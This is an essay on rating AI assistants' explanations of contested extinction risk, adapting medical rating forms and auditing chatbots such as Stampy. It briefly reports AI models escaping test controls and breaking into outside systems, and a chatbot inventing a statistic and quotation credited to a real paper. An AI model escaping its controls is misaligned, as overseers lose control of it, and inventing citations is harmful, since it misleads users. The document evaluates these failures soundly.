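# Judging the quality of AI assistants that explain contested catastrophic risks

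## What is being judged, and why it is hard

AI assistants answer questions in conversation, including questions about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Experts disagree widely about this, and no past case can settle it. A teacher, journalist or funder judging an assistant's explanation therefore has no answer key to check it against. The closest precedents come from medicine, where researchers have long rated written information for patients and have more recently audited chatbots.

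Some assistants cover a single subject, and the group that runs them usually has an interest in that subject. General chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, take questions on any subject and can search the web before answering.

Stampy, the chatbot on the website AISafety.info, is one of the dedicated kind. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started the site as an interactive list of questions and answers about existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. When *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* announced the site's opening in 2023, it had 280 human-written answers online, and paid editors had spent months improving the material. Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* preserves a copy of the home page from 20 March 2026, which still has the chatbot, above the warning "Stampy can be inaccurate. Always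 verify its sources." Alignment Research Feed lists a new answer from the site dated 26 February 2026. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal by Stampy's AI Safety Info, reports a "skeleton crew" and monthly spending of $6,000, half the usual amount. It also promises an improved chatbot, so any test of Stampy should record the date.

### From question to answer

Stampy works by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): a program searches a collection for relevant passages, and a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, writes an answer from them. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* gives the outline. With the usual details of the technique filled in, the steps are these:

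1. People choose the documents. The project publishes Stampy's collection under the name StampyAI; it includes selected posts from the discussion forum LessWrong, individually picked documents and YouTube channels.
2. A program cuts each document into short passages and keeps a link from each passage to its origin. It also converts each passage into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
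3. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and fetches the closest passages. A common measure of closeness treats the question and the passage as vectors *q* and *p* and takes the cosine of the angle between them, *q·p* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖), which approaches 1 as the two point in the same direction.
4. The program puts the question, the passages and some instructions into the model's context window, the text that the model can take in at once. The model writes a summary.
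5. The site shows the summary with links to the sources.

AISafety.info's stated policy is to skip this process and serve a human-written answer if one exists, but the matching has not always worked. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a set of unsigned notes on how visitors used the chatbot in summer 2024, describes a visitor who typed in a question and got a generated answer although the site had a human-written one. A tester therefore has to record whether each answer was human-written or generated, because the two are different products.

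AISafety.info's human-written page *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* shows how a qualification can get lost between the steps. It reports estimates from under 1% to over 90%. The "probabilities of extinction" it lists include 20% from Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what people want), and 19% from the researcher Katja Grace. The footnotes qualify both figures. Christiano's 20% is for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI being built, and Grace's 19% includes some scenarios without extinction. A visitor to the page can read the footnotes, but a program that splits the page into passages may separate a figure from its footnote. A model that receives only the passage with the figure will probably write "extinction" too.

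By opening the links under a generated answer, a reader can find that a source does not support the sentence citing it. But the links don't show whether the collection lacks a relevant document or the search missed a passage, and the summary looks equally tidy either way.

A general chatbot searches the web instead of the chosen collection. Nobody has vetted the pages, the results change from day to day, and the chatbot may skip the search. If it does, the answer relies on what the model learned in training, and the reader has no source to open.

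Sometimes the links are made up. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) presents a chatbot designed to convince people that AI could kill everyone. The chatbot gave a forum user called titotal a figure of 69% and a quotation, crediting both to a real paper that contained neither. Every link in that exchange was dead. MikhailSamin replied that a notice on the page warns of invented links, and that the problem comes up very rarely because most conversations are about arguments, not surveys. Neither of them gave an error rate, so we have one documented failure and only MikhailSamin's word that such failures are rare.

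### The alarm of September 2026

Until recently such failures reached a fairly small audience. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon insisted that the people building AI really hold these fears and that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

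Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Many people took Hubinger's reply for a blunder, or for deliberate fear marketing a few weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The same article explains why the 10% figure provoked such a strong reaction. Inside a laboratory, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. An assistant that repeats "10%" to a newcomer may well convey a different message from the one the researcher meant.

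Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to rank the ways AI might cause human extinction, according to 凤凰网's *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* (2026), a Chinese news report. All four answers put *Terminator*-style killer robots last and treated human misuse of AI, such as making biological weapons, as more pressing than an attack by AI itself. The answers otherwise differed enough that a person's main worry would depend on which chatbot they asked. In Gemini's ranking, loss of control over advanced AI was the most likely catastrophe. ChatGPT's answer emphasized misuse and the lack of consensus that extinction is likely. Claude's described a gradual loss of control as economies, politics and armies come to depend on AI.

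The next month the science writer Julian Cribb asked ChatGPT how AI could make humans extinct. *How AI thinks it might end humans* (Cribb, 2026) quotes the reply, which gives five routes, starting with loss of control. ChatGPT did not necessarily contradict itself, because the two questions differed and the first item on a list need not be the likeliest. But the two replies do show how little we can learn about an assistant from a single answer. Single answers also reach people who did not ask the question. Within days of the alarm, *Am întrebat inteligența artificială cum ar putea ucide omenirea* (Popa, 2026) and iefimerida.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη απαντάει αν και με ποιο τρόπο μπορεί να αφανίσει* (2026) had carried chatbots' replies to Romanian and Greek readers.

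### Why there is no answer key

A rater who checks a leaflet about a medicine can look up trials in which researchers counted who recovered, but no such counts exist for human extinction. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field who puts the odds at 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". An earlier version of AISafety.info's page on extinction said that we lack a base rate, meaning a record of how often civilisations like ours have died out, and that we cannot divide the future into equally likely cases, as we can with dice.

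Nobody can check a claim that the risk is 10%, but a judge can check a claim that Hinton has given 10–20%, provided that it makes clear what the figure is a probability of. Such claims often leave this out. Scribner points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The published estimates range from 99.99%, given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Different definitions may explain some of that spread, but they can hardly explain all of it.

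The experts also interpret the same evidence differently. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Coxon named that breach as one reason for speaking out. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security firm Trail of Bits, sees the incidents so far as generally security incidents. Dinaburg declines to predict the future and grants that alignment looks like the harder problem. Anthropic has also changed how it interprets its own models' break-ins. In July the company described three by its Claude models mainly as operational failures, but in September, after finding a fourth, it emphasized the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

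The parties also disagree about who the experts are, and the risk estimate depends heavily on that choice. For machine-learning researchers at large, the campaign group PauseAI gives medians of 5–10% from a 2023 survey, depending on the design of the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction, and the superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term geopolitical predictions, gave 0.4%. AISafety.info argues in a footnote to the low figures that the tournament's participants underestimated the speed of AI progress. When titotal asked the persuasion chatbot why anyone should trust it over the 95% of experts who do not think doom likely, it replied that most machine-learning experts have not studied the core arguments. That may be true, but excluding experts on such grounds can shrink any majority, so a judge needs a rule for handling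 this argument before reading the answers.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI sell the best-known chatbots and also build the systems whose danger is in dispute. An alarming answer might put off customers or invite regulation, but it might also advertise how powerful the product is, which is why some people suspect fear marketing. Charities that make chatbots have positions too. AISafety.info's home page opens with the warning that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to extinction. The appeal from Stampy's AI Safety Info describes an improved chatbot that "MIRI is happy with". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, and their probabilities of catastrophe are among the highest given.

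These roles overlap. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* reports that Stampy ran on Anthropic's Claude in 2024, so a company's model generated a charity's answers. Axios reports that Christiano, whose 20% figure appears on AISafety.info's page, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Because makers have a stake in the dispute, their word is not enough to show that their own assistants are fair, though a stake does not make an answer wrong.

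### Four kinds of quality

People who call an answer "good" or "reliable" may mean any of four things, and an answer can fail on one while passing on the rest. An example from outside AI is easier to follow because the truth is known. Suppose an assistant answers questions about a town behind a levee. The levee is 3 metres high, but the town council's report has a misprint that gives the height as 4 metres.

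Suppose a report says a levee is 4 metres high, but its true height is 3 metres. If an assistant writes "The levee is 4 metres high" and cites the report, it fails only on *accuracy*, which is whether a statement is true. If it writes "3 metres" and cites the same report, it fails only on *faithfulness*, which is whether the source contains what the statement attributes to it. The second error matters even though the reader gets the right height. An assistant that cites sources that don't support its statements will also do so when the statements are false, and readers will then be unable to use the sources to notice the error.

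Next, suppose the town's engineers are evenly split over whether the levee would survive a great flood, with serious calculations on both sides. The assistant correctly cites three engineers who expect it to hold and mentions none who expect it to fail. Every statement is true and every source supports it, but the reader comes away believing that engineers agree. This is a failure in the *fair treatment of disagreement*. Checking the statements one at a time won't reveal it, because the problem is what the assistant left out.

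Finally, the assistant describes the engineers' views fairly and gives its own estimate each spring of the chance that the river will rise above 2 metres. Its estimate is 70% in fifty springs, but the river passes 2 metres in only twenty of them, or 40%. The estimates are poorly *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. This shows only over the whole series. No single forecast was false, because a 70% chance allows for years when the river stays below 2 metres. Fifty springs are enough to check the levee forecasts, but no such series can exist for extinction.

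### The sample answer

The answer below, to the question "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", is an invented example, not the output of a real assistant. It cites real documents: the paper on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the Axios article on the September alarm, and the report on the 2022 forecasting tournament. Each row is meant to hold one statement, the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself, but a rater would have to check whether each row contains only one.

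| No. | Statement | Source given in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for extinction." | Survey paper |
| 2 | "Most experts therefore dismiss the risk." | Survey paper |
| 3 | "Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10–20%." | Axios report |
| 4 | "Superforecasters give much lower figures than domain experts." | Forecasting tournament report |
| 5 | "The danger comes mainly from systems escaping human control." | None |
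| 6 | "The true probability is about 10%." | None |

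## Writing a rating form from health-information instruments

Two people who read the sample answer without a list of questions will notice different faults. One may object to the unsourced 10% in statement 6 and the other to the word "therefore" in statement 2, and both may overlook the age of the sources. A rating form gives both the same questions and describes what each score means. DISCERN, which a team at Oxford wrote in the 1990s for judging leaflets about medical treatments, is probably the best form to start from. Its questions cover sources, balance and uncertainty, and raters need no medical knowledge to use it.

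### How DISCERN works

*The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) explains the form question by question. In questions 1 to 8, the rater judges a leaflet's reliability: whether it has clear aims, achieves them, is relevant to the reader, names its sources, dates them, is balanced, points to further help and admits uncertainty. Questions 9 to 15 concern the treatments: how each one works, its benefits and risks, what happens without treatment, the effect on quality of life, whether the patient has a choice, and whether the leaflet helps patients decide together with their doctors. Question 16 is an overall rating.

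Raters score each question from 1 (a definite no) to 5 (a definite yes). Anything else is "partially", and the rater picks 2, 3 or 4 according to how serious the shortcomings seem. Hints under the questions help raters choose a score. For example, a leaflet scores 5 on sources only if it cites a source beside its main claims and also lists it in full at the end. Doing only one of these gets a partial score. The overall rating is high if most questions score 4 or above, low if most score 2 or below, and moderate if the scores are mixed.

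The panel behind the form included hospital specialists, general practitioners, members of self-help groups, a health journalist and a representative of the Plain English Campaign. They analysed leaflets on heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome, which differed in how much good evidence was available. That range is useful here because a panel that had read only about well-studied treatments might have seen no need for a question on uncertainty. The panel tried a draft on new leaflets about the same conditions, and the team revised it. Then 15 information providers and 13 self-help group members tested the final form on leaflets from 19 national organisations.

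*DISCERN* (1999), the paper on these tests, reports agreement on the overall rating as a kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The panel reached 0.53, the information providers 0.40 and the self-help group members 0.23. Charnock reassures new users that testers "independently reached very similar conclusions" about overall quality, but 0.23 gives little support to that claim for the self-help group members, who were the closest to ordinary patients. Agreement was higher among people with experience of the form, so teachers using a similar one for the first time should expect agreement nearer to 0.23 than to 0.53.

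Charnock acknowledges that the form can't show whether a leaflet is accurate, because that would mean checking other sources, and DISCERN is designed for a patient to use alone. A leaflet that cites a badly flawed study for every claim can therefore score 5 on sources. Raters also can't judge completeness without other sources. They can see that a leaflet mentions some uncertainty but can't tell whether it mentions all of it.

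Charnock also forbids using single questions, or sets of them, separately, though a rater may skip a question that makes no sense for the topic, such as the one on "no treatment" for a leaflet about childbirth. Organisations may copy DISCERN only if they follow the handbook's instructions. Anyone who rewrites the questions should give the result a different name, and should probably ask the copyright holders before publishing it.

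Some users have instead added to the instrument. *AI Chatbots as Sources of STD Information* sorts total scores into bands from "very poor" (16–26) to "excellent" (63–75), while noting that no official bands seem to exist. The bands match neither possible range, because totals run from 15 to 75 with fifteen questions and from 16 to 80 with sixteen.

### What other instruments add

EQIP (Ensuring Quality Information for Patients) overlaps substantially with DISCERN but has simpler scoring, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. *Written patient information materials used in general practices* describes the long version, which has 18 criteria on content, 6 on identification (such as funding and publisher) and 12 on structure. DISCERN deliberately omits layout and readability. Two psychiatrists applied EQIP's 20-question version to chatbot answers in *Artificial intelligence as a source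 of psychotherapy-related psychoeducation*, which acknowledges that some items may fit conversational text poorly because EQIP's makers designed it for leaflets.

The JAMA benchmarks, named after the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, are four things that a medical website should display: its authors, the sources of its claims, its owner and sponsors, and the dates it was created and last updated. *The Use of Quality Benchmarking in Assessing Web Resources*, which lists them, also describes how some webmasters made a page look fresh by using a script that printed the visitor's current date after the words "last updated". Generated answers have the same defect, though nobody intends it, because the assistant writes the answer when the user asks, so it looks new even if the latest document behind it is three years old.

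*What Is the PEMAT?*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes two scores that the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool gives printed material. Seventeen items measure whether people of varied backgrounds can follow and explain the main messages, and seven measure whether they can tell what to do next. AHRQ warns that a text can be very understandable and still wrong. The first score would suit an explanation of AI risk, but the second would fit poorly. An asthma leaflet should tell patients what to do, but an answer about extinction could raise its score by urging readers to sign a petition, and someone judging the fairness of an explanation has no reason to reward that.

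DISCERN's biggest gap is numbers. Its questions on benefits and risks cover only whether a leaflet mentions any, and Charnock says explicitly that their size doesn't count. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) fill this gap for decision aids, the booklets and websites that help patients choose between options. In *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*, Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (2013) report that more than 100 people from 14 countries, including patients, voted on possible criteria, and that 74 criteria made the first checklist.

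*A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* gives the wording of the criteria on probabilities. A good aid specifies the group of patients a probability applies to (the reference class) and how often the outcome occurs in that group. It also lets the reader compare options over the same period and with the same denominator, instead of weighing "3 in 100 over five years" against "1 in 40 over ten". *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* adds other items from the same standards, including describing the uncertainty around a probability and giving both survival and death rates.

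Only part of this works for extinction, because there is no base rate and so no event rate to report. But an assistant can always state what the event is, the date by which it would happen, and who made the estimate.

Another IPDAS criterion needs care. *Development of a decision guide to support the elderly in decision making* includes, among its minimum requirements for a decision aid, showing the good and bad features of the options in equal detail. This protects patients from one-sided promotion of an option. But applying it to expert positions would require an assistant to give a view with two supporters as much room as one with two thousand, which invites false balance, the presentation of unequally supported positions as equals.

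### The adapted form

A form for rating answers about AI risk can keep nine of DISCERN's sixteen questions, with "answer" in place of "publication". Four others need new wording, and three new questions replace the remaining three. The form then has fifteen questions and an overall rating, as DISCERN does, but this coincidence is no reason to compare total scores between the two.

| DISCERN question | What happens to it | Hint for the rater |
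|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear aims | Stays | Is it clear which question the assistant is answering, for instance extinction or any catastrophe? |
| 2. Achieves its aims | Stays | Skip if question 1 scored 1. |
| 3. Relevance | Stays | Judge for a named reader, such as a pupil of 16 or a charity's grant officer. |
| 4. Sources | Stays | Look for a source beside each main claim, with enough detail to find it if the link dies. |
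| 5. Dates | Stays | Count the dates of the sources, never the date of the answer. |
| 6. Balance | Stays | Mark down alarmist wording, but don't treat an alarming claim as biased in itself. |
| 7. Further reading | Stays | For a 5, at least one item should come from outside the group that runs the assistant. |
| 8. Uncertainty | Stays | Look for gaps in knowledge and for differences between experts. |
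| 9. How each treatment works | "Does it describe how each claimed route to catastrophe would work?" | Look for steps, and for a sign of which steps nobody has yet observed. |
| 10. Benefits of each treatment | "Does it give reasons for expecting each route?" | Any reason counts. |
| 11. Risks of each treatment | "Does it give reasons for doubting each route?" | Any reason counts. |
| 12. No treatment | "Does it describe what experts expect if nothing is done?" | Is it clear what "nothing" means? |
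| 13. Quality of life | Drops out | |
| 14. More than one treatment choice | Drops out | Question 8 and the new question on attribution cover it. |
| 15. Shared decision-making | Drops out | The reader has no consultation to prepare for. |
| 16. Overall rating | Stays | |
| New: faithfulness | "Do the cited sources contain what the answer attributes to them?" | Open the sources. |
| New: attribution | "Is it clear who holds each view?" | "Experts" without a name or a group earns little. |
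| New: probabilities | "Is it clear what each figure is a probability of?" | Look for the event, the period and the estimator. |

Question 12 is the most awkward of the reworded questions. For a patient, doing nothing has a fairly definite meaning, and doctors have often seen the results. With AI, "nothing" could mean that companies continue their current work, including safety work, that they build more powerful systems and stop all safety work, or that nobody builds more powerful systems. Experts who give a probability of extinction seldom say which of these they mean, and most presumably assume that people will react to danger somehow. An assistant earns a 5 on this question only if the reader can tell which future it means.

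Question 9 has a different problem. Researchers can test how a drug acts on the body, but a route to extinction is a story about events that haven't happened. According to Volk and colleagues, patients' stories were the only topic on which the criteria fell short of the required score in the IPDAS vote, largely because voters were unsure whether such stories help readers or bias them. Those criteria went into the checklist only as extras for aids that use stories. A detailed account of an AI takeover could bias readers in the same way, so the hint includes marking the steps that nobody has observed. Statement 5 of the sample answer earns a 1 because it names escape from human control as the main danger but gives no steps.

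The form omits question 14, which could have been adapted as "Is it clear that experts hold more than one position?". An assistant that hides the disagreement already loses points under question 8, so including both questions would penalize the same fault twice.

The table omits the JAMA benchmarks on authorship and sponsorship because they apply to the assistant as a whole. A tester can record them once, on a cover sheet, with the operator, the funders, the underlying model and the date of the test. It is better if raters don't see that sheet until they have scored question 6. Charnock tells users to judge balance on the text alone, since an author's reputation is not a reliable guide to the quality of the information. This matters more here, because a rater who knows that an answer came from an AI company or a campaigning charity will probably find the slant they expect.

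The faithfulness question also changes how raters work. DISCERN users read only the leaflet, but raters here need two rounds. In the first, they see only the answer and rate it on questions 1 to 12, attribution and probabilities. In the second, they open the sources and rate faithfulness. They give the overall rating last. Faithfulness comes after the other questions because a rater who has just found an invented quotation will be reluctant to give the answer credit for its clear aims.

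### Score levels for two of the questions

DISCERN's guidance leaves the middle of the scale vague. A leaflet gets 2, 3 or 4 if it mentions uncertainty in an unclear or incomplete way, so three raters could all follow the guidance and give different scores. Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues (2009) addressed this problem in *Assessing the Quality of Decision Support Technologies*, where they turned the IPDAS checklist into a scoring instrument, IPDASi. They described each point of the scale for every item. They also used four points instead of five so that raters could not default to a neutral midpoint. A midpoint does less harm when the levels are described, because a rater has to find a particular fault before giving a 3.

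The next table does the same for one question that DISCERN already has and for one that is new.

| Score | Uncertainty | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The assistant states that the matter is uncertain or disputed, gives a reason, and treats no disputed point as settled. | Every figure comes with its event, its period and its estimator, and the assistant points out the difference if it compares unlike figures. |
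| 4 | As for 5, but without a reason. | As for 5, but the assistant compares unlike figures without pointing out the difference. |
| 3 | The assistant states the uncertainty or dispute but treats some lesser disputed point as settled. | Every figure comes with its event and its estimator, but at least one lacks a period. |
| 2 | The reader can only infer the dispute from differing figures or views, or the assistant states it and still answers the main question as if it were settled. | At least one figure lacks its event or its estimator, but another has both. |
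| 1 | The answer contains no sign of uncertainty or dispute. | No figure has both an event and an estimator. |

An answer without figures gets "not applicable" on the second question. Otherwise an assistant could score 5 by never giving a number, because it would avoid every fault in the column.

On uncertainty, the sample answer scores 2. It contains three signs of a dispute: the researchers' 5%, Hinton's 10–20% and the superforecasters' lower figures. Raters may disagree about whether statement 4, which reports that superforecasters and domain experts differ, states the dispute or lets the reader infer it. The score is the same either way, because statement 6 refers to "the true probability". Without statement 6, a rater who thought statement 4 states the dispute would give a 3, since statements 2 and 5 treat disputed points as settled, and a rater who thought otherwise would still give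 a 2. A pilot test is a good way to find such gaps. A one-line note would close this one by counting a reported difference between two named groups as stating a dispute.

The score for probabilities is also 2. Statement 1 has an event (extinction) and an estimator (researchers in a survey) but no period. In statement 3, the estimator is Hinton and the event is "it", which most readers will take to mean extinction. The rater skips statement 4 because it contains no number. The figure in statement 6 has no estimator, which rules out a score of 3. Statement 1 is good enough to prevent a score of 1.

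Neither score depends on whether the survey's question or Hinton's figure was really about extinction. That is a question of faithfulness, and a rater who considers it here will count one fault twice. The rater should also write down which statements decided each score, so that when two raters differ, the notes show whether they understood the level differently or one of them overlooked a sentence.

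### How much of DISCERN's validity survives

A form is valid if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. There is some reason to think the adapted form is valid, because it is based on DISCERN. The questions kept from DISCERN concern features that have little to do with medicine, such as whether a text has dates or admits that experts differ. The panel also chose them for conditions that included some poorly understood ones, so DISCERN had to work from the start where doctors lacked answers.

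Picker's *Information accreditation scheme testing phase* is a partial precedent. It reports a trial in which assessors used a revised IPDAS checklist on information from health and social care organisations. They scored consistently, and their scores matched their general impressions very closely. That match is weaker evidence for the checklist if the same assessor gave both the score and the impression, since anyone who likes a leaflet will tend to score it well. Picker also thought the checklist might need further changes for social care, which is much closer to medicine than AI risk is.

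Charnock's rule that DISCERN is a single procedure counts against the claim. The published kappas measure agreement between raters who applied the whole form to leaflets. Nobody has measured agreement on a version with three questions missing, four rewritten and three new. A leaflet also has to cover what patients might ask, while a chatbot's user can ask a follow-up question, so it isn't obvious how harshly to mark an omission.

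Invented references are the most serious problem for DISCERN, whose panel had little reason to expect them. A rater using DISCERN as intended, without checking other publications, would have given the persuasion chatbot credit for naming a source for its 69%. In a printed leaflet, a named source is some evidence of care because somebody had to look it up. A language model can produce a plausible reference without looking anything up, so a named source in its answer may be a much weaker sign of quality.

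The adapted form inherits a sensible choice of topics but not the kappas, so it would be wrong to say that an assistant rated with it was rated "with the validated DISCERN instrument". Adding more questions from respectable sources wouldn't validate it. *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation* (2025) merged eleven frameworks for health chatbots into one with 271 questions, and it still lists validation in real settings as a next step.

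Revalidating the form would mean roughly repeating what the Oxford team did. The panel would need people who disagree about AI risk, as well as teachers, journalists and ordinary users. Instead of three medical conditions, it could use three questions with different levels of evidence. One might be whether AI models have broken out of test environments, which companies have documented. Another might be whether chatbots make it easier to build biological weapons, for which the evidence is incomplete. The third would be how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The panel would draw criteria from real answers, test a draft on new answers and revise it. People who had no part in writing the form would then use it.

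Elwyn and colleagues show how much work a rating form takes. Their group of 25 researchers first tried the checklist on three decision aids, and five raters then tested a revised version on the same three. In the main study, eight trained raters scored 30 aids, with two raters for each. Their agreement on the total score, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.80. That measure is for continuous scores and can't be compared directly with DISCERN's kappas. Even with this agreement, each aid's score had a margin of about 7 points either way on a 100-point scale. So if two raters scored each answer, a 5-point difference between two assistants would probably not show that one was better.

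Adapted forms often come with another statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely scores on the items rise and fall together. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Generative AI* reports it for a Chinese version of PEMAT, at 0.802 for understandability and 0.615 for actionability. A high alpha would prove little about the adapted form, because an assistant can date its sources without attributing views, and vice versa.

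Damaging answers on purpose would be a more telling test. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) does this for medical chatbots. A model inserts errors into an answer, and graders score the original and the damaged copy independently. A tester could do the same with the sample answer by adding an estimator to statement 6 or attributing Hinton's figure to someone else. If raters' scores don't change in the right direction on the right question, the form isn't working, even if the raters agree with each other.

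### Criteria written for a single question

General questions on a rating form can miss specific omissions. An assistant could earn a 5 on uncertainty by saying that experts disagree because they define "doom" differently, without mentioning that there is no past case to calculate the risk from. To catch that omission, someone has to write down in advance what a good answer to the specific question put to the assistant contains.

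OpenAI did this for medicine in HealthBench, released in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it involved 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 different criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion carries points, from −10 for a serious fault to +10 for an essential merit. A grader, normally another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

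Here is a small invented set for "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", applied to the sample answer.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the median from a survey of AI researchers | +5 | Yes, statement 1 |
| Explains that there are no past cases from which to calculate the probability | +7 | No |
| Reports that superforecasters gave lower figures than specialists | +3 | Yes, statement 4 |
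| Presents one figure as the true probability | −6 | Yes, statement 6 |

The sum is 5 + 3 − 6 = 2, out of a possible 15, or 13%. If the last criterion deducted 3 points instead of 6, the score would be 33%. The choice between the two penalties rests only on the writer's opinion. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival medical test, similarly objects that people chose HealthBench's criteria and weights without a stated rationale or a formal link to the medical evidence. GAPS derives its criteria from clinical guidelines instead, which isn't possible for AI risk because no such guidelines exist.

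Specific criteria separate good answers from bad ones better than broad criteria do. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had language models choose between good and bad answers to HealthBench questions. The models used no criteria, five broad ones such as accuracy and completeness, 37 that many questions share, or criteria that physicians had written for the specific question. They chose correctly most often with the physicians' question-specific criteria. With the broad criteria, both answers often passed, so they tied. However, the test favors specific criteria, because Dhole produced the bad answers by telling a model to satisfy criteria from other, randomly chosen questions, so many of them presumably missed the point. Two real assistants would both address the question, and their faults would be harder to tell apart.

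OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. It appeared together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, so the company was presenting results on its own test as it launched its own service. Several of the same researchers also wrote MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), by outside researchers, applies 41,180 criteria from the original HealthBench to the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of those criteria, 35,028 were specific to one conversation. Others can therefore apply the criteria written for a question to any assistant that answers it.

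The criteria can be faulty even when experts write them. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) looked for criteria that bundle several requirements into one, split them up and graded the same answers again. Suppose a criterion gives 9 points for including at least one of three things: the researchers' median, the superforecasters' median, and the reason why nobody can calculate the probability. The sample answer contains only the first, because statement 4 gives no number. It earns all 9 points under the bundled criterion, but only 3 if each item is a separate criterion worth 3. On HealthBench Professional, splitting bundles of this "at least one" kind lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points in the conversations that contained them, but didn't change the ranking of the six models compared. A tester can therefore tolerate some bundling when comparing two assistants,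 but not when checking whether an assistant passes a fixed mark.

The choice of grader also changes scores. When *MeditronFO* (2026) regraded one model with a different grader, the model's score was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published figure on the full HealthBench and 6.4 points lower on the part with shared criteria.

Writing the criteria also takes a lot of work. At HealthBench's rate, forty questions about AI risk would need nearly 400 criteria. Language models have so far done poorly at writing them. In *RubricBench* (2026), people choosing the better of two answers were right 92% of the time with criteria written by people and 61% with criteria written by a model, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a model to write criteria about AI risk raises a further objection, because the model's maker has a stake in the dispute.

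Human writers of criteria also have positions, and HealthBench is least helpful as a guide here because physicians broadly agree about what a patient with chest pain needs to hear. A researcher who expects catastrophe might award 8 points for explaining why a capable AI would resist being switched off, while a sceptic might deduct 8 for presenting that as established. One workable rule is to have two people from opposite sides write criteria separately and to keep only those that both accept. The resulting list will be short, perhaps five criteria per question, and will tend to cover facts about who said what. That is enough to compare assistants if the raters also score every answer on the general form.

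Raters may be able to agree on whether an answer handles a contested question well even when experts disagree about the truth. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether an answer met one of the 34 shared criteria. The physicians split in 13.4% of cases where the medical question was open, almost the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Raters of AI-risk answers won't have the shared training that physicians have, so they may agree less. Missing context explained only a few per cent of the variation in disagreement, but it is easy to fix. The rating sheet should state who is supposed to have asked the question and why, because a frightened teenager and a grant-making foundation need different answers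 to "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

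## What audits of medical chatbots found

Researchers have used DISCERN to rate chatbots' answers about illness, and people testing answers about AI risk can learn from their results and mistakes. *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions* (Whittaker and Sun, 2025) combined 42 such studies, published up to July 2025, which contained 86 tests of a chatbot. In 49 of the tests (57%), the answers scored "good" or better, meaning at least 51 points out of 80.

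Only 10 tests (12%) produced text below college reading level. Users can easily get simpler text by asking for it. Whittaker and Sun put six questions from the earlier studies to ChatGPT-4o, and its answers averaged 28 on the Flesch scale, which estimates reading ease from word and sentence length and gives easier texts higher scores, up to 100. When they added a request to write at a sixth-grade level, the average rose to 75. Simpler wording may reduce the quality of the answers, though. In one of the 42 studies, adding "in simple terms" to the prompt made the answers easier to read but lowered the DISCERN score from 36 to 32.

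The 57% is a poor guide to today's assistants because 62% of the tests used versions 3 and 4 of ChatGPT, which are obsolete. Whittaker and Sun also found that the papers for 31 of the 42 studies (74%) don't describe how the researchers asked the questions, for instance whether they opened a new chat for each one. The method may have affected the scores. As the number of questions increased, scores rose in tests without these details but fell in tests where the researchers had apparently cleared the chat each time. Whittaker and Sun suspect that earlier questions in the same chat gave the chatbot useful context for later ones.

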